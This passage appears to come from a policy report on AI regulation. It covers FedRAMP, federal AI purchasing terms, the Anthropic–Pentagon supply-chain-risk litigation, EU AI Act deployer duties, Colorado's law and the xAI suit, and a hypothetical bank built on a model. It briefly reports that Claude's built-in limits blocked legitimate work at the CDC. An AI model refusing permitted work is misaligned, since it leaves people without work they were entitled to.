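A could also apply for a license. BIS would then consult the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. A 1995 executive order requires officials to decide a case or refer it upward within 90 days, although the deadline can be paused while they wait for information. An application normally has to name the people or companies that will receive the item, so A could apply for its foreign researchers and largest foreign customers, but not for the general public, whose names it doesn't have. A should probably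 file for its researchers on the first day, since they may have to fix the problem. For the public, A would have to persuade Commerce to withdraw the letter, as Anthropic did.

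## Government purchasing as a constraint

A government can constrain a developer, even without the power to license it, by refusing to buy unless the developer accepts its terms. Those terms bind only companies that want the contract. They start to work like general rules when a company finds it cheaper to build one product for everybody than a separate version for the government, or when the government also restricts whom else its suppliers may deal with.

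### Security approval for cloud services

A federal agency that wants to put its data on an outside cloud service normally has to choose one authorized under FedRAMP, the government's common security approval program. FedRAMP has three levels, based on how much damage a breach would do. The low level has 156 security controls, the moderate level 323 and the high level 410. Controls range from simple measures, such as locking an account after several wrong passwords, to expensive ones, such as keeping a second site ready to take over.

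On the traditional route, the provider describes how it meets each control and pays an accredited outside assessor to test the service. It also needs a sponsoring agency, which reviews the results and decides whether it can accept the remaining risk. Other agencies can then reuse the file. After authorization, the provider must scan for vulnerabilities every month, fix the serious ones within 30 days and be reassessed every year. An agency can withdraw its authorization if the provider falls behind.

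FedRAMP authorization has often taken a year or more. In 2024, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, collected estimates of its cost ranging from tens of thousands of dollars to millions. A small company may also struggle to find a sponsor, because agencies prefer to spend their time on services they already want. In March 2025, the program launched a faster route, FedRAMP 20x, which replaces much of the paperwork with automated checks and needs no sponsor. That August, the program began prioritizing AI chat services.

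Claude received FedRAMP authorization at the high level in June 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Company B could avoid much of the work by offering its model through a large cloud provider that is already authorized. Either way, FedRAMP covers the security of the service, not the behavior of the model, so a chatbot that invents court cases can still be authorized.

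### The software attestation and its repeal

The government tried a lighter method for ordinary software. In 2020, Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network management software and used it to break into at least nine federal agencies. President Biden responded with Executive Order 14028 in May 2021. The White House budget office then told agencies to use new software only if its producer had signed a form promising to follow certain secure development practices, such as protecting the computers used to build it.

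The first forms were due in June 2024. Producers didn't need an outside assessor, but signing a false form could lead to criminal charges or a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from a supplier that lied to get paid.

In his last week in office, President Biden ordered officials to start collecting evidence to support software companies' signed attestations. President Trump canceled that plan in June 2025, and in January 2026 the budget office withdrew the general requirement for attestations, calling it burdensome and unproven. Each agency now decides what to ask for and can still use the old form, so a software company has to read each contract to find out whether it must provide an attestation. Purchasing rules can be easy to reverse, since the budget office needed only a memo to end a requirement that covered most of the federal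 software market.

### Bans on named suppliers

Other purchasing rules exclude a supplier regardless of what it promises. In September 2017, the Department of Homeland Security gave civilian agencies 90 days to start removing antivirus software made by Kaspersky, a Russian company. Officials feared that Russian intelligence could use the software's deep access to computers to steal files. Congress then banned Kaspersky products throughout the federal government. Private customers could still buy them until 2024, when the Commerce Department banned sales to everyone in the country under a separate power over foreign technology in American networks.

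Congress went further with Chinese telecom equipment. Section 889 of the 2019 defense spending law has barred agencies since August 2019 from buying certain equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three makers of cameras and radios. Since August 2020, it has also barred them from contracting with a company that uses such equipment itself, with limited exceptions. An accounting firm with Huawei routers in its offices can lose its federal work, even if it doesn't use the routers for that work.

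The second part applies well beyond the government's own computers. A company with a small federal contract and a large private business has to replace the equipment or give up the contract, and most will replace it. Huawei challenged the law and lost in a Texas federal court in 2020, partly because the judge saw the law as a decision about how to spend public money rather than a punishment.

### Terms for buying AI

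Federal purchasing terms for AI come from several documents, and only some of them apply to any one contract.

| Document | Status | Main demands on the seller |
|---|---|---|
| Budget office memo M-25-21, April 2025 | Binds civilian and military agencies, except for national security systems | Information that agencies need to test and monitor high-impact uses |
| Budget office memo M-25-22, April 2025 | Covers purchases that agencies opened to bids from October 2025 | No training of commercial models on nonpublic government data without consent; help with switching suppliers; notice of new AI features |
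| Budget office memo M-26-04, December 2025 | Agencies had to adopt it by March 11, 2026 | Documents showing how a language model meets the "unbiased AI" principles |
| Department of War memo, January 2026 | Tells officials to add the term to all AI contracts | Permission for any lawful use |
| General Services Administration (GSA) draft clause, March 2026 | Binds a seller only if its contract includes the clause | Permission for any lawful government use; no refusals based on the seller's own policies |

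The "unbiased AI" principles come from an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025. A language model sold to the government must be truthful, acknowledge uncertainty and be ideologically neutral. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that developers must not build into their models. A developer may build in a political judgment if the user asks for it or can see it.

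There is no agreed test for whether a model is neutral, and the budget office mostly asks for paperwork. A seller must provide an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its limits, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. For some purchases, an agency can also ask about the model's system prompt, post-training and results on bias tests. The order tells agencies to avoid demanding the model's weights. A seller that breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem may have to pay for removing its model. A developer that already publishes a system card should find most of these requirements fairly easy to meet, but the neutrality standard is vague, and an official who dislikes a model's answers could cite it.

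The GSA's draft would require much more. The rest of the government buys through contracts the agency negotiates, so a standard clause in them could apply to most civilian sales. Besides the terms on use and refusals, the draft would require American-made AI and a report of security incidents within 72 hours. It would also make the company that signs the contract responsible for any other developer whose model it uses. After industry objections, the GSA left the clause out of the next update of its main contracts.

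The ban on refusals could conflict with a safety framework. Suppose Company A's framework commits it to block help with biological weapons, and a government laboratory asks for such help for a lawful defensive project. Company A could argue that it has no discretion because California law requires it to follow its framework. The government could reply that Company A wrote the framework and can change it. Company A would do better to resolve this before signing the contract, perhaps by offering a separate model for vetted laboratories.

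### The uses that Anthropic refused

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War was about the same kind of term. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for defense customers were already looser than its public ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

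In the fall of 2025, the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run weapons by itself, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was never written to address. He offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

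Matters then got worse after an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about the military's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies the operation, from press reports in the court record, as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use. But Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating the contract, wrote that the episode "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would disable its software.

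On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. It is hard to see how he could justify both threats, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use, even though the second implies that the government cannot do without it.

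Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designations on March 3. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

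### What the two statutes allow

Hegseth relied on two statutes that use the same phrase, "supply chain risk", but define it differently. Congress passed the first because it worried that foreign suppliers could slip malicious code or counterfeit parts into military systems. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, extends a similar power to other agencies.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
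|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add a function or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add a function, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| What the government can protect | National security systems | Information technology that an agency or its contractors use |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute doesn't require it in advance | Required in advance, unless an urgent security interest justifies delay |
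| Where the supplier can sue | Federal trial court | The D.C. Circuit only, within 60 days |

Under both statutes, the official must find in writing that excluding a supplier is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The official can then exclude the supplier from certain contracts and from subcontracts for the agency's work. Neither statute lets the Pentagon control everything its contractors buy. An aircraft maker may have to remove Claude from software it writes for the air force, but it can still use Claude to plan its private jet business.

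Hegseth ignored that limit in his February 27 announcement, which resembled the second part of Section 889. Congress had approved Section 889, but the government later conceded in court that no statute supported a ban on all business with Anthropic.

The announcement still hurt Anthropic commercially. More than 100 business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. One partner switched to another model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has no connection with the military. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A supplier can avoid an ordinary purchasing term by giving up the sale, but that doesn't help if the buyer's actions also alarm its other customers.

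### Conflicting rulings

Anthropic filed two cases on March 9 because the rules on where to sue differed. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction that suspended the president's directive, Hegseth's announcement and the § 3252 designation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) found the measures "likely unlawful". Lin did not order the department to keep buying Claude, and she had no power over the § 4713 designation.

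On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case, which it agreed to hear quickly. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during an active conflict. As a result, MeriTalk reported, Anthropic could not take part in Pentagon contracts, but other agencies could use Claude, and defense contractors could use it outside their Pentagon work.

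On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She held that § 3252 covers hidden sabotage, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. The department had also skipped safeguards. Its rules called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating with the company. Hegseth's letters to Congress didn't discuss less intrusive measures, although the statute required them to. Lin also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair chance to respond. She rejected only the claims against agencies that had taken no final action and the claim that the president had exceeded his powers.

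On September 25, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the § 4713 designation. Judge Gregory Katsas gave "manipulate" its plain meaning, to arrange or control something skillfully, and found that it requires no bad motive. In his view, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, which can deny the military a function, and Anthropic's reasons for doing so do not affect whether the definition applies.

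Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading "manipulate" as limited to the same kind of deceptive act as the rest of its list, which starts with sabotage and malicious functions. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that she had already called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the May hearing. Her reading seems better suited to a law about supply chain security. On the majority's reading, almost any software with a built-in limit could qualify, including software that stops a drone from flying near an airport. But the text says "any person" where the older statute says "adversary", so the majority had a real basis for treating the two laws differently.

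The two courts also disagreed about notice. The department cited urgency and told Anthropic about the § 4713 exclusion only after deciding on it. The D.C. Circuit held that any mistake was harmless, because Anthropic received the supporting documents on March 19, responded, and lost its request for reconsideration on June 3. In the § 3252 case, Lin found no urgency and would not assume that an earlier response would have made no difference. Her approach gives a supplier more protection, since an official who has publicly called a decision final is unlikely to change it.

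### Military control or retaliation

The government's best argument is that commanders should make military decisions because they answer to the president, and through him to voters, while a company's executives don't. A supplier that can decide which lawful operations its product will support has a kind of veto, and the military may discover this in the middle of a battle. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. It argued that a supplier's ability to withhold or alter important technology creates a risk even if the supplier never intends sabotage.

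The facts supported this argument less well than Michael first suggested. On March 17, he declared that Anthropic could shut Claude off or change it during an operation. A week later, he dropped that claim and wrote only about future updates. The department runs Claude on systems that Anthropic can't reach, and it tests each new version before using it. The contract prohibited the two uses, but Anthropic had no technical means to enforce those limits.

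Katsas thought the risk remained anyway, because the department will need newer versions of Claude and Anthropic decides how to train them. Claude's built-in limits had already stopped government users in some cases, including at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where staff had the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. That case shows that a model can refuse legitimate government work, but it is little evidence that its developer would sabotage a military operation.

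The argument for control is a very good reason not to buy Claude, and Anthropic never disputed the department's right to choose another supplier. It is less clear why the department also needed to designate the company. The department said contractors might still use Claude in their Pentagon work. Katsas accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of examining every use by every contractor. In the § 3252 case, Lin replied that ordinary purchasing rules already deal with risky subcontractors and that Michael's memo had not mentioned the problem.

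Anthropic argued that the designation was punishment for publicly criticizing the government. Its best evidence is Michael's memo, which lists the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. Hegseth's post also attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology".

The D.C. Circuit and Lin drew different conclusions about why Anthropic was designated a supply chain risk. Katsas, as quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), observed that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding and that the department had still given it a large contract. He concluded that the cause must have been Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. Lin observed that Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without any official calling them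 a risk, and concluded that the cause must have been Anthropic's public criticism. Amodei's statement of February 26 both refused the term and criticized it, so the timing can't show which of the two led to the designation.

The outcome depended partly on which side bore the burden of proof. After Lin found that speech was a substantial motive, she required the government to show that it would have acted the same way without that speech. The D.C. Circuit required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion. Michael's memo makes it hard to believe that publicity played no part. But the department would almost certainly have stopped buying Claude even if Amodei had refused in private, so the doubt is about whether publicity led to the designation, not the lost contract.

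### What remains open

The D.C. Circuit's decision did not overturn Lin's. According to Bot Mutiny, the judges had "no quarrel" with her reading of § 3252, because that statute is narrower. As a result, the department has lost one of its two designations, but the remaining one is enough to exclude Claude from the department's own systems and from its contractors' work for it. The two courts reached conflicting conclusions on free speech about the same events.

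Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal Lin's ruling.

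The reach of the § 4713 reasoning is still unclear. Katsas relied on both the limits Anthropic trains into Claude and its contract terms. A developer that gives the military a model with no built-in refusals and sets limits only by contract might have a better case. But the majority repeatedly treated the refusal to sign as the central issue. Heads of civilian agencies also have the § 4713 power and could try to use it against a supplier that refuses a similar term.

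Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar point about all technology suppliers. CCIA is a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, but its concern is reasonable, because software companies routinely limit what customers may do with their products and few thought of those limits as a national security risk.

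After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The law doesn't require them to stop entirely, but a contractor with thousands of employees may find it cheaper to remove Claude everywhere than to prove that nobody used it on a Pentagon project. Anthropic could then lose many of the private sales that Hegseth had no power to ban.

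### A designation compared with a FedRAMP refusal

A company that fails to get FedRAMP authorization also loses government business, but the two instruments differ on all five questions used to compare AI rules with older ones.

| | FedRAMP refusal | Supply chain risk designation |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The company applies and its service falls short, or no agency accepts the risk | An agency head decides that a supplier poses a risk |
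| Timing | Before an agency starts to use the service | At any time, even after years of use |
| Object | One cloud service | A supplier's products, including those inside contractors' work |
| Who checks | A paid outside assessor, then government officials | The agency's own officials, with a court afterward |
| Sanction | Loss of federal cloud sales until the company fixes the problem | Exclusion from the agency's contracts and subcontracts, with no fixed end |

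The most important practical difference is whether the company can fix the problem by improving its security. A cloud provider that fails FedRAMP gets a list of missing controls and can add them and reapply. If Company A refused to allow autonomous weapons and the Pentagon designated it, improving its security would not help. It would have to change its terms or persuade the secretary to withdraw the designation.

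Other customers also learn very little from a FedRAMP refusal. Thousands of good cloud services have no authorization, mostly because their owners never applied. A designation publicly labels the supplier a danger to national security, which may deter a bank or hospital even though it can still legally buy from the supplier.

Company A can avoid FedRAMP by not selling cloud services to the federal government, but the risk of designation is harder to avoid. Section 4713 covers products that reach an agency through a contractor, so a defense firm that builds on A's API could bring A within the statute even if A has never signed a government contract.

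## Duties of companies that deploy AI systems

Most companies that use AI never train a large model, so the framework, reporting and pre-release rules don't apply to them. Their duties depend on what they use AI for. An employer that uses software to rank job applicants may have to give them a notice and an explanation, even if the software is small enough to run on a laptop.

A frontier model can help any customer with a weapon, so its developer is the natural party to test for that ability and block it. The harm from a wrongly refused mortgage depends on how much the lender relies on the score and whether anyone checks the refusals, and Company A knows neither about its customers. Training compute is also a poor guide to this harm, because even a formula with 20 variables can discriminate.

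The EU AI Act classifies systems as "high-risk" by how they are used, not by a compute threshold. The listed uses include hiring, school admissions, policing, public benefits and deciding whether an individual can get credit. The high-risk category also covers AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts. The list leaves out some harmful uses. For example, it probably doesn't cover software that predicts which tenants will complain to their landlord, whereas Colorado's new law covers decisions about housing.

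### When a deployer becomes a developer

In EU law, a deployer that changes an AI system enough takes on the duties of its provider. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, this happens in three situations:

1. **Rebranding.** The company puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A contract can allocate the work differently.
2. **Substantial modification.** The company changes a high-risk system in a way that the original provider's compliance assessment did not foresee, and the change affects compliance or the system's intended purpose.
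3. **A new purpose.** The company turns a system that wasn't high-risk into one that is, for example by setting up a general chatbot to rank job applicants.

It is less clear whether a manager who pastes three résumés into a chatbot has changed its purpose or only misused it.

These rules concern the finished system, while the one-third compute test for fine-tuning determines whether a company becomes the provider of the underlying model. A company can easily become the provider of a high-risk system even if Company A remains the provider of the model inside it.

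### The EU timetable

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved several of the Act's dates because, according to its preamble, technical standards were late and governments hadn't set up national authorities in time.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on practices such as harmful manipulation and social scoring; a duty to train staff who work with AI |
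| August 2, 2026 | Disclosure rules in Article 50 |
| December 2, 2026 | Ban on "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marks for generative systems sold before August 2026 |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring and credit |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |
| August 2, 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

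The Omnibus also weakened the training duty. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act divides disclosure duties between providers and deployers, as Wilson Sonsini set out in August. Providers must ensure that chatbot users are told they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious, and must put machine-readable marks on synthetic text, images, audio and video. Deployers must label deepfakes. They must also label AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. They must tell people when a system is used to recognize their emotions or categorize them by biometric features.

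A company that builds a customer chatbot on Company A's model is the provider of that chatbot, so it must give the notice itself. It can rely on the marks that A's model already adds to the output. More than 180 organizations had signed a voluntary code on marking and labeling when the rules started, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

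The nudification ban covers realistic sexual or intimate depictions of identifiable people without their explicit consent. A provider violates the ban by selling a system intended to make such material. A provider also violates it if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system and the system lacks adequate safeguards, such as refusal training or output filters. A deployer violates the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. An advertising agency that makes shoe pictures with an image generator that lacks adequate safeguards hasn't violated the ban, although the generator's provider may have.

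### What a high-risk deployer must do

From December 2027, a company that uses a high-risk system will have to follow the provider's instructions. The other main duties come from the European Commission's *Article 26*:

- **Human oversight.** The deployer assigns people with the competence, training and authority to oversee the system.
- **Input data.** Where the deployer controls the data that goes in, it makes sure that the data is relevant and representative enough.
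- **Monitoring.** If the system seems to pose a risk to health, safety or basic rights, the deployer stops using it and tells the provider and the authorities. It reports serious incidents immediately.
- **Logs.** It keeps the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them.
- **Notice.** It tells people when the system makes or assists a decision about them. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

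Some deployers must also assess an AI system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services and, as Freshfields points out, anyone who uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The assessment describes how the deployer will use the system, whom it will affect, how it could harm them, how people will oversee it and what the deployer will do if harm occurs. The deployer sends the results to the authority and updates the assessment when the facts change. The Omnibus lets the deployer refer to its data protection assessment instead of repeating the same material.

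Companies may find oversight the hardest of these duties to prove. The IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, warns that many teams offer an organizational chart as evidence. A regulator would want the reviewer's name, the events that make the reviewer step in, and a record of what the reviewer did. Even that record may not prove oversight, because a reviewer could click "approve" 300 times a day without examining what they approve.

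### Colorado's law and the xAI lawsuit

Colorado passed the first broad American law on algorithmic discrimination, SB 24-205, in May 2024. It would have required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by high-risk systems. Legislators delayed its start from February 2026 to June 30, 2026, as Lowenstein Sandler recounts, and then replaced it before it took effect.

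The AI company xAI sued over Colorado's AI law on April 9, 2026, arguing that an AI model is a form of protected expression, according to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration’s Challenge to CO’s AI Law & More* (2026). The U.S. Justice Department joined the suit on April 24 as part of a wider federal campaign against state AI laws. It objected to the Colorado law's exception for algorithms that aim to increase diversity or "redress historic discrimination", and argued that such laws force models to produce false results.

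The state, xAI and the Justice Department then jointly asked the court to pause the case because the legislature might change the law. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that a magistrate judge protected companies from penalties for any alleged violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction.

Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaces the Colorado AI Act, on May 14. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes the new law as focused on transparency, documentation and consumer rights. It applies to automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people, in areas such as lending, jobs, housing, insurance and health care.

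A deployer must give notice that it uses such a tool, and a prominent public notice is enough. If a person is refused or given materially worse terms, the deployer must also describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language, and tell the person how to correct wrong data (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The person can't demand a correction of the score itself.

California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's law, January 1, 2027, but cover fewer systems. When an employer's software ranks applicants and a recruiter picks from the list, Colorado's law would apply if the ranking had more than a trivial effect on the outcome. California's rules would not apply if the recruiter understood the ranking, considered other relevant information and had real authority to depart from it. An employer can therefore avoid California's rules by giving recruiters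 this larger role, which is arguably what the rules are meant to encourage.

As of December 2026, Colorado's replacement law has not taken effect, and its details are unsettled. Attorney General Phil Weiser published interim draft rules on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that technology and banking groups wanted more time. Weiser's office promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations." In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the promise doesn't bind the office, and asked for at least 12 months to comply after the rules are final. The first objection is fair, because a company can't plan around enforcement priorities that the office is free to change.

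The lawsuit also continues. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was still suspended. But the judge's order concerned the old law, so a deployer would be unwise to assume that it also covers the new one. xAI's free-speech argument looks weaker against the new law, because courts generally accept a duty to give customers factual notices more readily than a rule about what a model may produce.

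### Labeling in China and South Korea

Four Chinese agencies issued labeling measures that took effect on September 1, 2025. Services that generate content must add a hidden label to the file's metadata and, when the content could mislead the public, a label that people can see or hear. Platforms that distribute the content must check the metadata. If they find no hidden label but detect signs of AI, they must mark the post as suspected synthetic content. A user can ask for a file without the visible or audible label but must accept responsibility for labeling it, and the service must keep a record of the request for at least six months. EU law puts no comparable general duty on platforms to look for unlabeled material.

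South Korea's AI Basic Act imposes duties based on how AI is used, in addition to those based on its compute threshold. Companies that offer products built on generative AI must tell users in advance that the product uses AI and label the output. The act also has a "high-impact" category, which expressly includes hiring and loan screening. Companies whose AI falls into this category must manage risks, explain the main criteria behind a result as far as technically possible, provide human oversight and keep records. The act covers businesses that build AI or offer products and services with it. Customers who only receive the service have rights under the act but no duties.

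### A bank builds on Company A's model

Suppose a French bank builds a loan-screening tool on Company A's API. The tool reads a person's application and bank statements, gives a score from 0 to 100 and recommends whether to approve the loan. A loan officer then makes the decision. The bank launches the tool in January 2028.

The tool is high-risk because it judges an individual's creditworthiness. A tool that only detected fraud or assessed companies would not be high-risk. The bank is the provider because it developed the tool and uses it under its own name, and it is also the deployer. If it had bought a finished tool from a vendor and used it unchanged, it would be only the deployer.

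As the tool's provider, the bank must manage the tool's risks, check its data for bias, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and test for accuracy and security. It can assess its own compliance, but must register the tool in an EU database before using it. As deployer, the bank must carry out the rights assessment, train its loan officers, monitor the results and tell applicants that it uses AI. It meets the monitoring duty if it complies with banking rules on internal governance. A refused applicant can ask the bank to explain the tool's role in the decision.

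Company A must give the bank enough documentation to understand the model's abilities and limits, a duty that has applied since August 2025. It isn't the provider of the tool and owes the applicants nothing under these rules. From December 2027, A and the bank must also agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the bank needs to comply. The original Act didn't include AI models in the list of supplied items that require such an agreement. The Omnibus added them, and made breaches punishable, after the negotiations covered in MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*.

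| Information | Direction | Why the other side needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Known limits and failure modes | A to bank | To decide where a loan officer must check the result |
| Results of bias tests, and a description of the training data | A to bank | To find out whether the model treats groups differently |
| Access for testing, with a fixed model version | A to bank | To test the model that the bank will actually use |
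| Advance notice of changes and retirement dates | A to bank | To repeat the tests before the tool changes |
| The intended use and the people affected | Bank to A | To judge whether the model is suitable |
| Serious errors and incidents | Bank to A | To fix faults that may affect other customers |

The last row depends on the contract. Article 26 requires a deployer to report incidents to the provider of the high-risk system, but here the bank is itself the provider.

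If the bank launched the tool in November 2027 instead, it would have no high-risk duties until it significantly changed the tool's design. This gives companies a reason to launch early. The exemption might not last long for a tool built on another company's model, because A will eventually retire the version the bank uses. Replacing it with a new model would probably count as a significant change.

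The GDPR already restricts decisions made solely by automated means if they seriously affect a person. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A bank therefore can't safely avoid the restriction by employing a loan officer who nearly always follows a scoring tool's recommendation.

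### Where the division breaks down

The bank is responsible for the tool's results, but only Company A has some of the facts needed to explain them. Suppose the bank runs the same application under a typically French name and a typically Algerian one, and the second scores six points lower. The bank can measure the gap but can't tell whether it comes from A's training data, A's later fine-tuning or the bank's own instructions to the model. It can rewrite the instructions, add a correction or stop using the tool. If A updates the model a month later, the bank has to repeat its tests.

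Explaining automated decisions is just as difficult. In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet's Austrian business, the same court held that a person can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used in such a decision. The bank could prompt the model for an explanation and pass it on, but the explanations a language model generates don't always match how it produced its answer.

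Supervision has a similar gap. The bank will mostly answer to its national financial supervisor, while A answers to the Commission's AI Office. Each authority starts with only some of the facts, but a supervisor that can't get information about the model can ask the AI Office to enforce access.

Contracts can make the imbalance worse. A's standard terms could disclaim accuracy, make the customer responsible for legal compliance and require the customer to cover A's losses if an applicant sues. A large bank might negotiate, and it has unusual leverage because DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, requires audit rights in contracts for technology that supports critical functions. A small company buying a hiring tool would probably have to accept the terms or go without the tool.

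The AI Act only partly prevents this. A company that supplies a complete AI system, such as a chatbot, has no duty to help a customer that turns it into a high-risk system if the company has clearly stated that this isn't allowed. The duty to make a written agreement has no such exception, but the Act doesn't say in detail what "necessary" information means, so the stronger party has most of the influence over what the agreement includes. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements. It has also opened a channel for companies that build on an AI model to report the model's provider, though a company that depends on that provider may hesitate to use it.

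Colorado's SB 26-189 voids contract terms that would make one party pay for the other's own discriminatory acts (Holland & Knight, 2026). If A's conduct caused the discrimination, A couldn't use its contract to make the bank pay, but someone would still have to prove which of them caused it.

### Data processors and shared responsibility

Under the GDPR, the controller is the company that decides why and how to use personal data, and the processor is the company that handles the data on the controller's documented instructions. A processor that starts to decide the purposes becomes a controller for that use, much as a deployer becomes a provider by giving an AI system a new purpose. The GDPR also lists what the contract between them must contain, including security measures, help with people's requests about their data, deletion of data and the controller's right to audit, while the AI Act's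 provision on written agreements is much vaguer.

Cloud companies similarly divide security duties with their customers, an arrangement they call shared responsibility. With a rented server, the provider typically protects the buildings, hardware and virtualization software, and the customer protects its own programs, data and access settings. In 2019, an intruder used a badly configured firewall at the bank Capital One to copy data on about 100 million Americans from Amazon's cloud. Capital One was responsible for the firewall under this arrangement, and the US banking regulator penalized the bank.

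That division of responsibility works because each party controls its own part of the system and can check it. Capital One could have inspected and corrected the firewall without asking Amazon how its servers worked. Similarly, a data processor is supposed to follow the controller's instructions. A model follows instructions too, but its developer has largely determined, through training, how it interprets them and what it does when they don't cover a case. A bank can instruct the model to ignore an applicant's ethnicity and still get scores that vary with it. Neither party has disobeyed an instruction or misconfigured anything, so a rule that holds the party at fault responsible may not apply to either.

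The older division between controller and processor still applies to the data itself. When the bank sends applicants' bank statements through the API, A will normally be its processor and must protect them, use them only as instructed and delete them when the service ends. If A trained its next model on those statements for its own purposes, it would become a controller for that use and would need its own legal basis.

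## Penalties, corrective orders and liability for harm

A company that breaks its duties may have to pay a fine, change or withdraw its product, or compensate the people it harmed. Since August 2, 2026, the EU has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models and order them to make changes. By early December it had not fined any, but it was reportedly close to opening its first formal cases.

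### What the EU AI Office can do, in order

1. **Dialogue.** Officials discuss a provider's risk assessments and safeguards with it informally. European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls this a "first tool of choice".
2. **Information request.** The office asks for documents and answers by a deadline.
3. **Evaluation.** The office or its outside experts test the model.
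4. **Required measures.** The office tells the provider to comply with the Act or reduce a risk. If the provider offers suitable commitments, the European Commission can make them binding and end the matter there.
5. **Restriction, withdrawal or recall.** The provider has to limit sales of the model in the EU or take it off the market.
6. **Fine.** The Commission opens proceedings, sends the provider its preliminary findings and then decides.

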